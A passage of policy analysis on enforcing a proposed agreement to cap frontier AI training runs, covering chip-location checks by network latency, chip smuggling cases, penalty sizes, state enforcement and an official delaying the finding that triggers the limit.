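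A signatory that moves a training run to another country is still bound, but the run becomes harder to detect. One remedy is to check where chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of being contacted is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators can mislead the check by delaying replies, using unusually fast connections or taking over one of the servers.

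Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore read the machines' labels and also test whether the machines work.

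Lau and colleagues report that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule addressing Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centers, and that Nvidia later said it would make some overseas cloud providers verify chip locations. A chip's location does not show who is using it, so Commerce could also require foreign data centers to report their customers' use as a condition of receiving American chips. Commerce would need accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, because its export office has too few staff and outdated technology. Foreign governments might also object to American access to customer records.

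### A developer breaches after losing its state regulators

Under the clause, the federal government can sue a developer that exceeds the limit, but state law does not come back into force, and nobody else can act if federal officials do nothing.

Congress should let state attorneys general enforce the agreement, and it should end a developer's relief from state law once a court finds a serious breach. Restoring state law would be slow to help if states had dismissed their specialists and the developer had stopped keeping the required records. The developer would therefore have to keep those records while the relief lasts, which would reduce the relief's value.

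Fines also have to be large. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day, for Colossus 1 and part of a second data center. The June House draft's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day would add only about 2% to that cost, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would add about a quarter. A better penalty would bar the developer from using or selling the model until the Secretary approved it. This would remove most of the profit from cheating, but the developer could still use what it had learned to build its next model.

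Other signatories will want to leave if a rival gains from a breach. The agreement could let them leave if a court has not stopped the breach within 60 days. This would keep honest developers from being the only ones following the limit, but one slow judge could then cause the whole agreement to collapse.

### The official delays the finding

Suppose developers with 95 percent of capacity have signed, but the Secretary has not published the finding that starts the agreement. The limit does not bind them, and the fallback ban does not apply because enough developers accepted. They could use the gap to start the runs they had promised not to start.

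A Secretary might delay for political reasons or because of a conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chips. Regardless of the inquiry's outcome, a limit on training could affect chip sales, so the statute should bar anyone with a financial stake in chipmakers or developers from making the finding that triggers the rules.

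Congress could let any signatory or state ask a court to order the finding, and require a ruling within 30 days. To prevent a rush of training in the meantime, signatories could promise to respect the limit for 60 days from the deadline if enough of them have accepted it. They would be bound briefly before getting any relief. Disputes over shares could still delay the case, so developers should have to bring any challenge to the Secretary's figures before anyone signs.

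A quicker repair would make the finding automatic on day 120 unless the Secretary identified a specific defect in an acceptance. This would stop the Secretary from delaying the law by staying silent, but it would also strengthen the claim that private companies had brought the law into effect by themselves. The Supreme Court has accepted agency approval even when officials grant it very freely, but it has not said whether silence counts as approval.
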